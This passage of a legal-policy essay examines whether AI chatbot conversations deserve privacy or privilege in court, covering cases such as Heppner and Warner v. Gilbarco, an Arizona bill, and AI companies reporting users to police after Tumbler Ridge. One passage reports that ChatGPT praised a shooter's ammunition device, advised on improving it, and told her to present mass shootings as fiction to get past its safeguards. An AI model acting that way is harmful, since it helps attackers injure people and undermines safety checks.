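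The boundary is also vague. In her Saturday message, Dana recalls approving the claim knowing it was false, and asks whether that was wrong. The question is exploratory in McCarthy-Jones's sense, but the detectives want the recollection. A judge could try to protect the question and release the recollection, but "was it wrong?" makes little sense without the fact it refers to. People who knew the rule could also phrase their plans as musings. And somebody has to read a conversation to find out whether it was exploratory, which already intrudes on the person's privacy.

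Germany has a partial answer to this last problem. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on covert police searches of computers, which inevitably collect private material. It required the state to avoid collecting material from the core as far as it can, then to screen what it has collected and delete anything from the core without using it. Somebody still reads the material, so the protection is weaker than the word "absolute" suggests, but the state can't use what was read to convict anyone.

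A more serious worry is that absolute protection would shield people who are planning violence, such as a kidnapper who asks a chatbot how long a child can go without water. German law deals with some such cases by treating remarks that themselves commit a crime differently from remarks about a past one. In 2005 the BGH also left open whether the state could use a kidnapper's talk to himself only to find the child, and not as evidence at his trial. Such a rule would separate rescue from prosecution, and Choi's offer of immunity has a similar purpose. Asking for instructions is also arguably preparation rather than deliberation.

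These replies mainly address future danger, so they don't help in the Cologne case, where the woman was presumably already dead. The BGH accepted that excluding the recordings might let a murderer go free. People who want to protect AI conversations as thought have to accept the same possibility in more cases, because far more people type to chatbots than confess aloud in a bugged car.

The rule can also hurt innocent people. In 2005 the BGH found it hard to imagine forbidding a defendant to use his own recorded words if they showed his innocence. But in 2011 it held that nobody could use the husband's words for or against any of the three defendants. If a court applied that rule to Dana's log, her colleague could not use the log to show that Dana had known about the padded hours all along.

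Supporters sometimes reply that the law is already moving toward their view. An April 2026 opinion piece in the Deseret News cites Colorado, which treats neural data as sensitive information, and Chile, which has added protection for the mind to its constitution. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. But these measures deal mainly with devices that measure or alter the nervous system. Colorado's law covers information obtained by measuring nervous-system activity, and California's similar law expressly excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data. Both are consumer-privacy laws, which chiefly regulate companies and don't specify when a judge should refuse a warrant.

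Protecting brain signals but not conversations with AI is odd. In the interview about her book, Farahany said that consumer headsets were good at detecting fatigue or relaxation and less good at turning brain activity into words, though she expected that gap to close quickly. Shen (2013) had warned that too much talk of *1984* and *Minority Report* can separate the legal debate from what brain science can do. An investigator would learn much less from a headband recording that Dana was tired on Wednesday than from the paragraph she wrote about her marriage.

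Lawmakers do have a reason to treat the two differently. Dana could have kept the paragraph to herself, but she can't stop her brain from producing signals, and a machine that reads them bypasses her choice about what to disclose. Supporters of the thought view can answer that people who have got used to reasoning in dialogue, and do it badly alone, have less and less of this choice. That may be true of some users, and Otto's case shows why it would matter. The argument is weaker for Dana, who had a sister to call and could have thought about the job on her way to work.

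## The view that AI conversations should be legally privileged

If Dana had emailed her Saturday question to a lawyer, legal privilege would stop a prosecutor from using it against her, even if detectives found the email under a valid warrant. People who hold this view want the same protection to apply, at least sometimes, when she asks an AI system.

The warrant rule governs whether police may search for a conversation, and once they have satisfied it, a prosecutor can normally use what they find. A privilege usually takes effect later, after police have seized the conversation. A court can then have a filter team remove privileged material, and the prosecution can't use it at trial. Roth and Wexler report in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that courts have consistently refused to block warrants for stored communications in advance on grounds of privilege. Richard Kim's challenge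 to the warrant for his ChatGPT records also failed.

### Why courts exclude some conversations

The usual justification for attorney-client privilege is that people need candid advice. A lawyer who hears only the flattering parts of a story will advise badly, and clients would leave out the rest if a court could make the lawyer repeat it. On one theory, the privilege deprives courts of little evidence, because clients would not have made most of the damaging statements without it. On another, protecting dignity justifies the loss of evidence, because a person in legal trouble should be able to speak freely to at least one person on their side.

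The Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The law professor Ira Robbins recounts in *Against an AI Privilege* that the Court relied on the existence of such a privilege in almost every state and on agreement among clinicians that treatment depends on confidentiality.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed "something like 'AI privilege'" in a post on X. He thought talking to an AI system should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) reports that Altman warned in an interview the next month that young people use ChatGPT "like a therapist or life coach" without the confidentiality a therapist offers.

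### *United States v. Heppner*

Eight months after Altman's post, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. He believed it was the first decision in the country on the question.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had received a grand jury subpoena and had lawyers. He used Claude, without his lawyers suggesting it, to prepare reports on his defense strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make, and later gave them the reports. When the FBI arrested him in November, agents searched his home under a warrant that he did not challenge and took about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge had ruled.

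Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are meant to be confidential, are kept confidential, and are made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff held that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Some commentators had compared typing to Claude with using an online word processor. Rakoff replied that word processing isn't privileged in itself either, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from Robbins.

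He also held that the exchanges were not confidential, mainly because of Anthropic's privacy policy. In it, the company told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, trained its models on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". The lack of confidentiality also affected some information from Heppner's lawyers that he had typed in. Rakoff said that any privilege in it ended when Heppner shared it with Claude and Anthropic.

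Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, but they admitted they hadn't told him to. Rakoff therefore asked instead whether Heppner was seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it recommended a qualified attorney. Heppner later gave the reports to his lawyers, but giving a lawyer an unprivileged document doesn't make it privileged.

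Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff applied the appeals court's rule for criminal cases, under which a lawyer must have prepared the material or asked for it. He said the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect it.

The opinion leaves open whether the privilege could cover AI use directed by a lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent in the same way. At the hearing, he also suggested that the documents could cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent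 By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026).

InvestmentNews' *GWG, Beneficient boss guilty of all charges in securities fraud trial* reports that the trial ended in guilty verdicts on all charges. The court scheduled sentencing for October 7, 2026, according to AltsWire's *Former GWG Chairman Found Guilty in Scheme That Wiped Out $1B*. Rakoff's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Settling the point even for New York would take a decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him.

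### *Warner v. Gilbarco* and the cases after it

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a judge in Michigan protected another user's chats in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. She answered that they "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) report that the defendants also argued she had given up any protection by putting litigation material into a public AI system.

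Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti rejected the demand, treating the chats as work product that showed her own thinking about the case. A litigant loses that protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Patti held that using ChatGPT does neither because AI programs "are tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes his warning that the opposite rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

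Two later rulings reached similar conclusions. In March, a federal court in Colorado protected the AI-assisted preparation of another man who was suing without a lawyer, in *Morgan v. V2X*. The court also ordered him to name the tool he had used, so that the defendant could check whether its confidential documents were safe. In June, a Texas business court judge read a company executive's ChatGPT conversations, which the plaintiff in *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive* had withheld, and ruled that a person who isn't a lawyer can create protected work product with a chatbot, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The judge also ordered the executive to identify every document from the other side that he had put into ChatGPT, ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

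These cases contradict *Heppner* less than the headlines suggested. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, and The Texas Lawbook reports that the Texas judge didn't either. That privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection, since telling almost any outsider can destroy it. The federal civil work-product rule also covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, while Rakoff applied a narrower rule for criminal cases. A federal criminal rule does protect a defendant's own documents, but it limits what he must disclose in pretrial discovery, and the FBI had taken Heppner's under a warrant.

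Some of the disagreement remains. Companies normally can't appear in court without a lawyer, so the executive's protection in the Texas case can't depend on his acting as his own lawyer. Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff was wrong about work product, because the federal rules protect what parties write as well as what their lawyers write. In *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) reply that he had to follow a Second Circuit precedent more than twenty years old.

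The dispute over that precedent has little to do with AI. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has also refused to protect material that clients prepare themselves. In a 2017 Alabama case, a defendant failed to protect notes he had emailed himself about what to discuss with his lawyers. Heppner's work-product claim might therefore have failed even if he had written his reports by hand.

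None of these rulings would protect Dana's Saturday question, because she had no lawyer and wasn't preparing for a lawsuit. The drafts of her letter to the landlord have a better chance of protection. If she already expected to sue for the deposit when she wrote them, she could cite *Warner* if the landlord's lawyer asked to see the draft with the threat about the tax office.

### A notepad or an adviser?

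The most direct attack on *Heppner* comes from Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of a company that makes AI tools for courts. They say Rakoff mistook a machine for a person taking part in a conversation. In their account, which Langan and colleagues summarize, sharing information with a third party destroys privilege because the listener might testify about it, have to produce it, or choose to pass it on. Claude can't testify or decide to betray a confidence. They would ask whether the information was already privileged and, if so, whether putting it through the software created any of those risks. Lawyers already keep clients' papers on cloud services without losing privilege.

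Langan and colleagues offer the fullest defense. A word processor stores what Heppner types, but Claude writes new replies to it, much as a person would, and some systems remember earlier conversations. Prompts may also be used for training, and models sometimes reproduce their training data, so a distinctive prompt could in theory appear in a reply to a stranger. Researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early model, and substantial parts of copyrighted books from later systems, including a version of Claude.

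The training argument is the weaker half of this defense. Langan and colleagues concede that the risk may be small enough to count as reasonable, and Anthropic lets users opt out of training, so privilege would depend on a setting that many people never look at. The point about conversation is harder to dismiss, because Heppner didn't just record his thoughts but also asked for analysis and got it.

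McCormack and Klapper's argument also has a gap, which Roth and Wexler illustrate with the example of a diary. A client tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, and that night he writes the same thing in his diary. Writing the entry doesn't waive the privilege for what he told the lawyer, but the entry itself isn't privileged, and police can use it. Likewise, showing that Heppner didn't waive the privilege for his lawyers' advice doesn't show that his exchanges with Claude are privileged, which would take a separate argument.

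Notes that a client makes for a meeting with a lawyer can be privileged, and courts have accepted this for notes in Google Docs. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents because he had shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude first. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) find it inconsistent that Rakoff treats Claude as software when asking whether it could be a lawyer, but as a third party to whom Heppner told secrets when considering confidentiality. They think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer. Many cloud services have privacy terms like Anthropic's, and in 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms did not end a user's expectation of privacy in his email.

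People who want to protect AI conversations have a similar problem with consistency. If they treat the system as a notepad, Dana told nobody anything on Saturday. That helps her argue that police need a warrant, and it helped the plaintiff in *Warner*. But a notepad gives no advice, and diaries aren't privileged. If they treat the system as an adviser, as Altman's comparison with lawyers and doctors implies, there is something for a privilege to protect. But then Dana has confided in someone, and an investigator can argue that she accepted the risk of her words being repeated.

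A lawyer's client avoids this dilemma because the lawyer is an adviser with an enforceable duty of confidentiality. AI providers make promises in terms of service that they can change. A workable privilege for advice from AI systems would therefore probably need a law that imposes that duty on providers.

Roth and Wexler think courts can do a lot without choosing between the labels. Under *Kovel*, a communication with an outsider stays privileged if it is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client's consultation with the lawyer. They point out, against both Robbins and some of Rakoff's critics, that the lawyer needn't have arranged the outsider's involvement. A client who speaks little English can bring her own interpreter, and by the same reasoning, a client who uses a chatbot to organize her records or find words her lawyer will understand might qualify.

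However, some courts apply this test strictly. One requires the outsider to be "nearly indispensable", and the Second Circuit has refused to protect a lawyer's talks with an investment banker even though the talks significantly helped the lawyer advise his client. Roth and Wexler admit that Heppner might also have lost under their test. The test also applies only when a lawyer is involved, so it doesn't protect people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford one.

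### Protection for people without lawyers

Vyas starts with people without lawyers, who were involved in about 42% of the civil cases filed in federal trial courts in 2021. Vyas describes how such a person can lose the privacy of her preparation. During a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, the other side's lawyer asks whether she has consulted ChatGPT. She says yes, and the lawyer demands the conversations. To resist, she has to know that the work-product doctrine exists.

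Even if she objects in time, the doctrine may protect her only partly. An opponent can obtain ordinary work product, such as a summary of what a witness said, by showing a substantial need for it. The civil rule gives much stronger protection to a lawyer's opinions and legal theories, but its text doesn't mention a party's own, and courts disagree about whether people who represent themselves get this protection. Vyas would extend it to them and have it cover the AI system's replies. Under this proposal, judges would follow a set procedure for handling the conversations and, as a backstop, could exclude a conversation under Rule 403, which lets them keep out evidence that is more unfairly prejudicial than useful.

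Courts would lose little evidence under this design. The opponent can still question the litigant under oath about what happened, and loses access only to her rehearsal of the argument. She couldn't use the protection to hide a fraud she was committing with the system's help, since the usual exception for crime and fraud would apply. Providers gain almost nothing, because the protection belongs to the litigant and covers only what she prepared for a case. This design is also the easiest to adopt, since courts could establish much of it by interpreting the existing rule.

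Legal protection that applies only to preparing for litigation covers too little. It leaves out people who ask about a rash or a failing marriage, or who want to understand a contract before signing it.

### A privilege for legal or medical advice

Arizona considered a broader proposal in 2026. HB 2410 would have privileged a person's communication with an AI system if that person could have claimed privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The operative text of the Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (2026) is one sentence long. According to Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*, the bill's main sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that good legal or medical advice requires people to disclose everything relevant, including things they did wrong. He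 wanted courts to work out the details.

The Arizona House passed H.B. 2410 by 53 votes to 4 on February 23 (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee held the bill on March 11, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from June 14.

The best argument for a law like this is that, without one, keeping the privilege may depend on what a person can pay. A client who can pay for a human interpreter, at $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant, at $300 to $500, can keep the privilege when she needs help communicating with her lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar object that someone who uses an AI system for the same work may lose it. Vyas cites an estimate that 92% of the substantial civil legal needs of low-income Americans go unmet, and many of these people will have no lawyer to be candid with. Robbins accepts that some people turn to AI because they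 can't get care, but he thinks this calls for better services rather than a rule of evidence.

The Arizona wording would have been hard to apply to Dana, because nobody can say which professional she would otherwise have asked on Saturday. Her conversation would have been privileged with a lawyer, might have been with a priest if she was making a confession, and would not have been with a career coach. Her lawyer would naturally say she wanted legal advice. Robbins predicted this difficulty before the bill existed. He argues that courts can't sort billions of conversations by purpose after the fact, and that a "legal mode" or "therapy mode" would encourage people to relabel whatever they wanted to hide. A company could also run an awkward business document through a chatbot and claim the exchange was privileged.

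The bill contained no exceptions, so courts would presumably have applied those that already exist for the human privileges. Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover requests for help with a continuing or future crime. Dana's question about a claim she had already approved would be protected, but a request for help with altering the timesheets would not. Roth and Wexler say a Florida suspect's questions about how to conceal a crime should certainly stay available to prosecutors.

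Arizona's privilege for behavioral health professionals already has an exception for clients who are a clear and imminent danger to other people, and therapists may have a duty to warn. The bill didn't specify whether an AI provider would have had that duty, or which profession's exceptions would have applied to a conversation that moved from a custody dispute to a threat.

A New York bill would make providers liable when their chatbots give certain kinds of professional advice, even with a disclaimer, according to TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots*. A state could adopt this policy and also make AI conversations privileged without contradiction. Attorney-client privilege already protects a client who reasonably mistakes an impostor for a lawyer, because the privilege exists to protect the client.

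### A general privilege

The broadest design would cover intimate conversations with AI systems on any subject. It would avoid sorting them by purpose and protect Dana on all three days. But it would exclude far more evidence. The jury in a murder trial might never learn that the accused had asked a chatbot about shooting people, and Dana's colleague would also lose the evidence in her log.

The argument that privilege encourages candor is weakest for AI conversations. It works for lawyers partly because clients would otherwise keep quiet, so the privilege deprives courts of little evidence. But people already tell AI systems about their crimes, illnesses and marriages without any privilege. Robbins concludes that any gain in candor is speculative, while the loss of evidence is real. That could change if cases like *Heppner* make people more guarded, but a court would want proof first. Roth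 and Wexler point out that any federal judge can recognize a new privilege, but *Jaffee* rested on decades of state practice and clinical experience, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Robbins would protect these conversations through confidentiality laws instead. Providers would have to delete sensitive chats quickly, limit their use in training, and submit to audits. Judges would supervise disclosure in emergencies and could redact private passages in lawsuits. These rules would address much of what people fear from providers and from opponents in civil suits. But if Dana's log still existed when detectives arrived with a warrant, a prosecutor could read her Saturday question to a jury.

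### What providers would gain

A privilege would benefit AI companies as well as their users. Robbins warns that companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" without having to make the product safer. With a broad privilege, OpenAI could also act in its users' name to resist demands for chat logs like those from the newspapers and the Tumbler Ridge families, while keeping evidence about its own conduct from the people suing it. Companies might raise the same objection when regulators want to know how a system responds to suicidal users.

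Ordinary privilege law offers a partial remedy, because attorney-client privilege belongs to the client and only the client can waive it. If an AI privilege worked the same way, a user who sued her provider could waive it and use her own chats as evidence. Parents suing over a child's death could probably waive it on behalf of the estate. The rule would not help people injured by a user, because they couldn't waive his privilege. The privilege would also outlast the user, as attorney-client privilege outlasts the client. A legislature could deal with this by barring providers from invoking the privilege in suits over their own products, but the Arizona bill included no such limit.

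## The view that AI companies should watch for danger and tell the police

A therapist who learns that a patient means to kill someone can usually break confidence to prevent it. Some people think AI companies should do the same, even if their users lose some privacy. Someone planning a killing may say nothing to friends, relatives or a doctor and still type the plan to a chatbot. The provider is then the only party that can act, because police can't seek a warrant for a conversation they don't know exists. If the provider doesn't call the police, people may die who would otherwise have been saved.

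The case of a Florida man whom OpenAI reported in 2026 is probably the best public example of this working. According to a police affidavit described in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), he began writing in March about plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, including waiting by her car after volleyball practice to shoot her. In May OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted police in Palm Beach County. The police identified the woman and found anonymous texts he had sent her, such as "Cant wait to smell you". The texts were evidence from outside the chat log that he was doing more than fantasizing.

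Supporters of monitoring also point to a case in which OpenAI saw warning signs and did not call the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits *The Wall Street Journal* with first reporting the debate. Company leaders decided the conversations did not meet the threshold for a report, and OpenAI banned the account without notifying anyone.

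The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said the attack also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after police released her name.

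OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks later, writing that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company was also cautious because referring users too often could distress young people when officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI. Sam Altman later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reports.

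Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack the following February. Officers might have spoken to the family and looked for guns in the house, or they might have found no grounds to act. The ban did not make anyone safer, because she carried on with another account. A rule requiring OpenAI to report every banned user would go too far, since it bans people for many lesser violations. But banning someone over violence without considering who else should know is hard to defend. OpenAI did consider it, and its leaders overruled the employees who wanted to call the police.

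The negligence lawsuits against OpenAI in California rest on more than its failure to call the police. According to CP24's summary of two *Mother Jones* articles, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer as "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If this is accurate, OpenAI's product helped her, which makes it much harder to argue that the company was a bystander with no duty to act.

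On December 3, 2026, Judge Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, because the company had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court documents. The press had already published many of the exchanges. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. No person or public body from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more the motions had been pending.

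The user was dead, so the only party defending the privacy of her conversations was the company they might embarrass. Corley denied even the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that ChatGPT's replies to a user who had called herself a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases. She allowed redactions for advice on explosives and other weapons and ordered the release of the rest on December 8. The logs may help readers judge whether the employees who wanted to call the police had interpreted the conversations better.

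### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. Software first scans what users type and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which can consider a passage at greater length. When the software flags something, trained staff read it with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

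The meaning of that threshold has changed since June 2025. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria "several months" before her letter, apparently before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts banned under the old criteria, which might have identified this one in time. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the software's thresholds.

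In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson would not tell *The Washington Post* how many users the company had reported. On October 30 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals from July to September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome, and that outsiders cannot check the number. Anthropic and the other large providers do not appear to have published a comparable count.

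OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian government. The allegation is that for two months the farmer used ChatGPT to discuss killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that he wanted to hire a hit man to kill both himself and the boy. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

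The referral may have saved the boy's life. But if the lawyer is right, investigators had only half the conversation. The other half could show whether the man raised the subject himself or was continuing a story the system had helped write. The police need that context at least as much as OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to read messages in context.

### What the law lets a provider disclose

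The legal article *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Stored Communications Act generally forbids the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of communications. The Act makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may then give the contents to a government agency without a judge's approval or a request from the police. This disclosure is optional, so a provider that stays silent does not break the Act.

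The exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency. If Dana threatened her colleague's life, the provider could send the police that threat, but not her remarks about her marriage unless they related to the threat. It could not use the exception to report the padded overtime claim, because the claim endangers nobody. The Act also defines a government agency as an American one. That may be why the information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI, and it could complicate OpenAI's promise of direct contact with Canadian police.

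A vague plan with no date doesn't fit easily into an exception for emergencies. But the exception requires only a good-faith belief, and several OpenAI employees thought in June 2025 that the danger was imminent, so the company could probably have relied on it then.

If the Act turns out not to cover chatbots, providers won't need the exception. A provider could then tell the police about Dana's overtime claim as well, unless its own promises or another privacy law stopped it.

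### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that scans its users' conversations on its own initiative doesn't violate it. Police may also repeat a private search without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that an agent could look inside without a warrant because he learned nothing that the employees had not already discovered. By the same reasoning, if an OpenAI reviewer reads Dana's threat and sends it to the police, officers can read it too. They would normally need a warrant to search the rest of her account.

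Human review therefore matters legally as well as practically. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child sexual abuse, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer should have gotten a warrant before opening them, because he saw more than Google had. Other appeals courts have been more lenient when software finds an exact match with a known file. But a threat in a chat rarely matches a known file, so police who rely on a software flag alone would have a weaker argument for reading the chat without a warrant.

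The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company's searches if the company is acting for the state. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after major accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted railroads to carry them out and share the results.

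A law requiring AI companies to scan every conversation for violent plans would involve the state more deeply than those optional tests did. Courts could treat each scan as a warrantless government search of a person nobody suspected. The Court upheld the railroad tests as a safety measure, but in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and given the results to police. Scanning conversations to report users looks more like the hospital's program.

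People who want more monitoring in the United States have a practical reason not to make it compulsory, since a court might exclude the evidence that a compulsory scan turned up. Congress has avoided this problem with images of child sexual abuse by requiring providers to report the images they know about but expressly not requiring them to look for any. Appeals courts have relied on this distinction when treating companies' voluntary scanning as private. Legislators could write a similar rule for plans to kill, but a company could then escape the duty to report by not looking.

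The pressure for a legal duty to report is stronger in Canada, which has a different constitution. Eby supports a national threshold for when AI companies would have to report people who are plotting violence, according to 620 CKRM, a Saskatchewan radio station. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says a law is possible but reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

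Canada's federal government introduced a bill on June 10, 2026, according to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and establish protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the duties are unclear and the penalties can reach 3% of global revenue, so companies will monitor and disclose more conversations to be safe. The objection is plausible because a company is more likely to face lawsuits and bad press for missing a killer than for reporting a harmless person.

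### A therapist's duty to warn

The usual model for a duty to act is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

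In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The suits against OpenAI allege negligence in a California court, so *Tarasoff* is an obvious precedent.

*Tarasoff* supports warning potential victims better than it supports telling the police, who had known about Poddar and released him. The same court limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood, and did so soon after the county released him. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. An AI company will often be in the same position, with a user who seems dangerous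 and no idea whom to warn. OpenAI's revised criteria don't require the user to name a target, so in this respect they are broader than the duty California's courts imposed.

A provider also has a different relationship with the person it is judging than a therapist does. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant, and may be able to change his treatment or have him admitted to a hospital. An OpenAI reviewer reads a stranger's words and can mainly ban him or call someone. The reviewer may have months of conversations to read, which is more than many therapists have heard, but can't ask the user a question and watch his reaction.

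Therapists and AI providers also differ in scale. A therapist hears from a few dozen people who have come for help, while a provider's software examines what every user types, and almost none of those users are planning to harm anyone.

### Rare plans and false alarms

When something is very rare, even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a killing. If the provider's software catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless users, it will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so about 99.9% of its flags will be wrong.

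The harmless people might include a crime novelist and a man frightened by his own violent thoughts. Dana could be among them if she had typed that she could kill her colleague for getting her into this. (How far dark thoughts show intent is a separate question.)

Defenders of monitoring reply that people check the software's flags and report only the worst cases to the police. Suppose that reviewers clear 99% of the flagged users who are harmless and report 90% of those who are planning harm. With a higher threshold for reporting, they would clear 99.9% of the harmless users but report only half of those planning harm.

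| Stage | Planning a killing | Harmless | Share who are planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Software flags | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewers report, ordinary threshold | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Reviewers report, high threshold | 50 | 100 | 33% |

This is a strong reply, because review reduces an unmanageable list to one that a police force could work through. Many people would accept 1,000 mistaken visits for a chance to stop 89 killings, at least if the visits were calm conversations at the door. They would be less willing if some visits led to weeks in custody on disputed evidence, as in the Brazilian case, or if frightened officers arrived expecting a gunman.

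But the higher threshold, which spares 900 harmless people, also misses 39 more planners. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's leaders applied the stricter standard, and the user later killed people. Under the more flexible criteria the company has since adopted, it would have reported that account, but it will presumably also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Better reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake, but at any given level of skill a provider has to trade one for the other.

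The threshold also doesn't protect privacy at the earlier stage. In the example, staff clear 100,000 harmless people by reading their conversations without a judge's approval.

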